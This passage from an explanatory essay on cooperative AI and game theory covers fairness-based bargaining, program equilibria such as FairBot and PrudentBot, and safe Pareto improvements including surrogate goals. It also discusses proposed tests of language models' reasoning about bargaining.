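Yudkowsky's original proposal, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, used lists of fallback bargains rather than randomness. Each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair, and each bargain on its list is worse for the other side than the last. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, suppose the first agent thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. They might settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each gets less than the other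 considers fair, so neither gains by exaggerating its claim, and both do better than the 8 each would get if both defected throughout.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each agent gets exactly what the other considers fair, which here gives 11 and 12. But an agent's view of fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so, as other commenters noted, an agent could reduce its rival's share out of spite or as a threat without reducing its own. Yudkowsky's version discourages this because an agent loses some of its own payoff with each step away from what the other side considers fair.

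### Programs that read each other's code

A policy of refusing unfair demands deters only rivals who know about it. Rivals can know each other's policies exactly if they act through programs that can read each other's source code.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values climate work at 2 units per dollar, cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and cleaning the other town's streets at 0. Whatever the other does, each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, so each ends up with 30,000 units. If both gave to climate work instead, each would get 40,000.

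Suppose each fund must submit a program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. The funds then play a new game in which they choose programs instead of actions. A *program equilibrium*, which Tennenholtz described in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, so neither fund can gain by changing only its own program. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching because the other's program would then defect.

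This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't affect what the program does. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never cooperate this way.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program, called FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz and colleagues, shows that two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will.

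The proof uses *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic. If a suitable formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and the statement will be true.
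3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements.

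However, FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though it could earn more by defecting against them. PrudentBot is a variant that defects against these programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. The table shows what the program in each row earns, using the payoffs from the extortion example.

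| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The unconditional cooperator gets 0 against PrudentBot, which is below its security level of 1. It could have avoided this by being willing to defect, so the low payoff results from its strategy rather than a lack of intelligence.

The original FairBot can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided that length is large enough.

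Another program uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating outright, so the chain eventually ends in cooperation, which every level above copies. Against a program that always defects, its average payoff is 0.99, just below its security level. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduced this approach, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this kind can also cooperate with ones that rely on proofs.

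These results remove one reason greater ability can hurt. Two capable agents can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without trusting each other. But each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code the other will run, and must be able to prove something about that code or simulate it. This is much harder for a large neural network than for a program of a few lines. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the theory assumes rational designers choose the programs, so it doesn't explain how an AI system could learn to reason this way.

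### Transparency doesn't decide the shares

Mutual cooperation is an obvious agreement to aim for in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the demand game has no such agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob submit the same program, which specifies a division of the 10 units. It names its player's assigned share if the other program is identical, and 10 otherwise. With a division of 5 and 5, this is a program equilibrium, because a player who submitted a different program would get nothing. A division of 9 and 1 is also an equilibrium for the same reason, whichever player gets the 9.

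Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*. They typically show that if players can make their commitments depend on each other's, almost any possible outcome that gives each player at least its security level can be an equilibrium. In the demand game the security level is 0, so this condition rules out no division. Two programs that insist on different divisions will still clash, even if each can read and understand all of the other's code.

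In Chicken, the drivers might agree to toss a coin to decide who yields, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each driver expects the other to yield without an agreement, both expect a payoff of 1 and neither will accept the coin toss. Asking the drivers what they expect may not help, because both have a reason to claim that they expect to win.

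### Making conflict cheaper without deciding who wins

Agents who can't agree on the shares may still agree on a less destructive way to fight over them. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents play that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have played without it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both countries demand it, their armies go to war.

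| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could agree not to raise armies, and tell their commissions to treat the case where both demand the desert as if it were still worth −3 to each. The commissions then face the same choice as before, but if both demand the desert, no war follows and the real result is worth 1 to each country. The other three outcomes are unchanged, so every outcome is at least as good for both countries as before, and neither has to predict what the commissions will do.

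The instruction to treat the clash as a disaster is essential. If the commissions valued it at its real worth of 1, each would always demand the desert, and both countries would get 1. A country that had expected its rival to refrain would reject the agreement, because it could have got 2 without it.

The gain can be substantial. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the countries fight in one case out of 16 and average 0.75 each, compared with 1 each under the agreement.

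Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument requires several conditions:

- The commissions never choose an action that is always worse than some other one, and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play.
- They play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names.
- Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, and otherwise its commission demands the desert with an army.
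- Without the agreement, each country would get at least its security level.

The second condition is the most doubtful. A commission that knows the war isn't real may be bolder, even if its pay depends on the payoffs in the table. Names and context can also affect which equilibrium people expect. Still, this condition is much weaker than an agreement about what is fair.

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't prevent one side from exploiting the other by taking an unfair share. If one commission always refrains, its country still gets 0 while the other gets 2. The agreement only limits the damage when neither side gives way, so it works best alongside a separate policy for deciding what to demand.

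### Selling the risk of a crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the drivers in Chicken can gain if their payoffs are in money and an outsider will bet on the result. Otherwise, the game seems to leave little to improve, because the payoffs add up to 0 unless the drivers crash.

Before driving, both drivers write down "yield" or "stand firm" and commit to a rule based on what they wrote. If both wrote "stand firm", they both actually yield, but each pays 10 to whoever holds a certain ticket. Otherwise they pay each other where necessary so that each gets the usual payoff. Choosing a word is then as risky as playing real Chicken, so the drivers should write what they would have done in the real game.

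The drivers sell the ticket beforehand. In the mixed equilibrium, both write "stand firm" one time in a hundred, so the ticket is worth 20/100 = 0.2 on average. Selling it at that price gives them 0.1 each whatever happens, which raises each driver's average payoff from −0.1 to 0. The buyer breaks even on average. This works only if the buyer can't influence what the drivers write and the sale price doesn't change what each driver expects the other to write.

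The scheme builds on *token games*, in which players make symbolic moves and commit to real actions that depend on those moves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) and tested how often safe Pareto improvements exist in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions. Token games with payments between the players produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger on average.

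But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. Several improvements usually exist, and each player may prefer a different one, so the players face a new bargaining problem over how to divide the gains. If they can't agree, they lose only the improvement, since they can still play the original game.

### Would each side agree?

An improvement that benefits everyone can still look risky to each side. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two main forms that agreements on such improvements might take between AI systems. In *simulated conflict*, the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulated war. With a *surrogate goal*, an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about the original one. Rivals then have a reason to threaten the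 new goal, and carrying out the threat doesn't harm the original goal.

In both cases, a rival might demand more because conflict has become less harmful. An agent can address this by joining only if its rival's demands would have been the same had it stayed out, a condition DiGiovanni calls *participation independence*. This condition doesn't help against a rival who refuses to take part and demands more from agents that do.

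*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, studies programs that "renegotiate". If their original demands would clash, they move to an outcome that is better for both agents. The paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part in renegotiation and neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In Chicken, a driver would then never get less than −1, even when both had originally decided to stand firm.

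The result requires agents to commit independently and to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They must also believe that rivals won't punish them for taking part. DiGiovanni questions these assumptions and is looking for weaker ones. He still expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, unless an early mistake rules them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve this, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

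It is unclear whether current language models understand these ideas well enough to avoid such mistakes. DiGiovanni reports that they have mostly been poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though they help with some conceptual tasks. A follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), proposes more systematic tests of whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or reject a safe improvement because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. The tests would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between models that delegate to other agents.

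The finding so far is anecdotal and concerns how well models reason about bargaining, not what they earn when they bargain, so it doesn't show whether a weaker model could exploit a stronger one.
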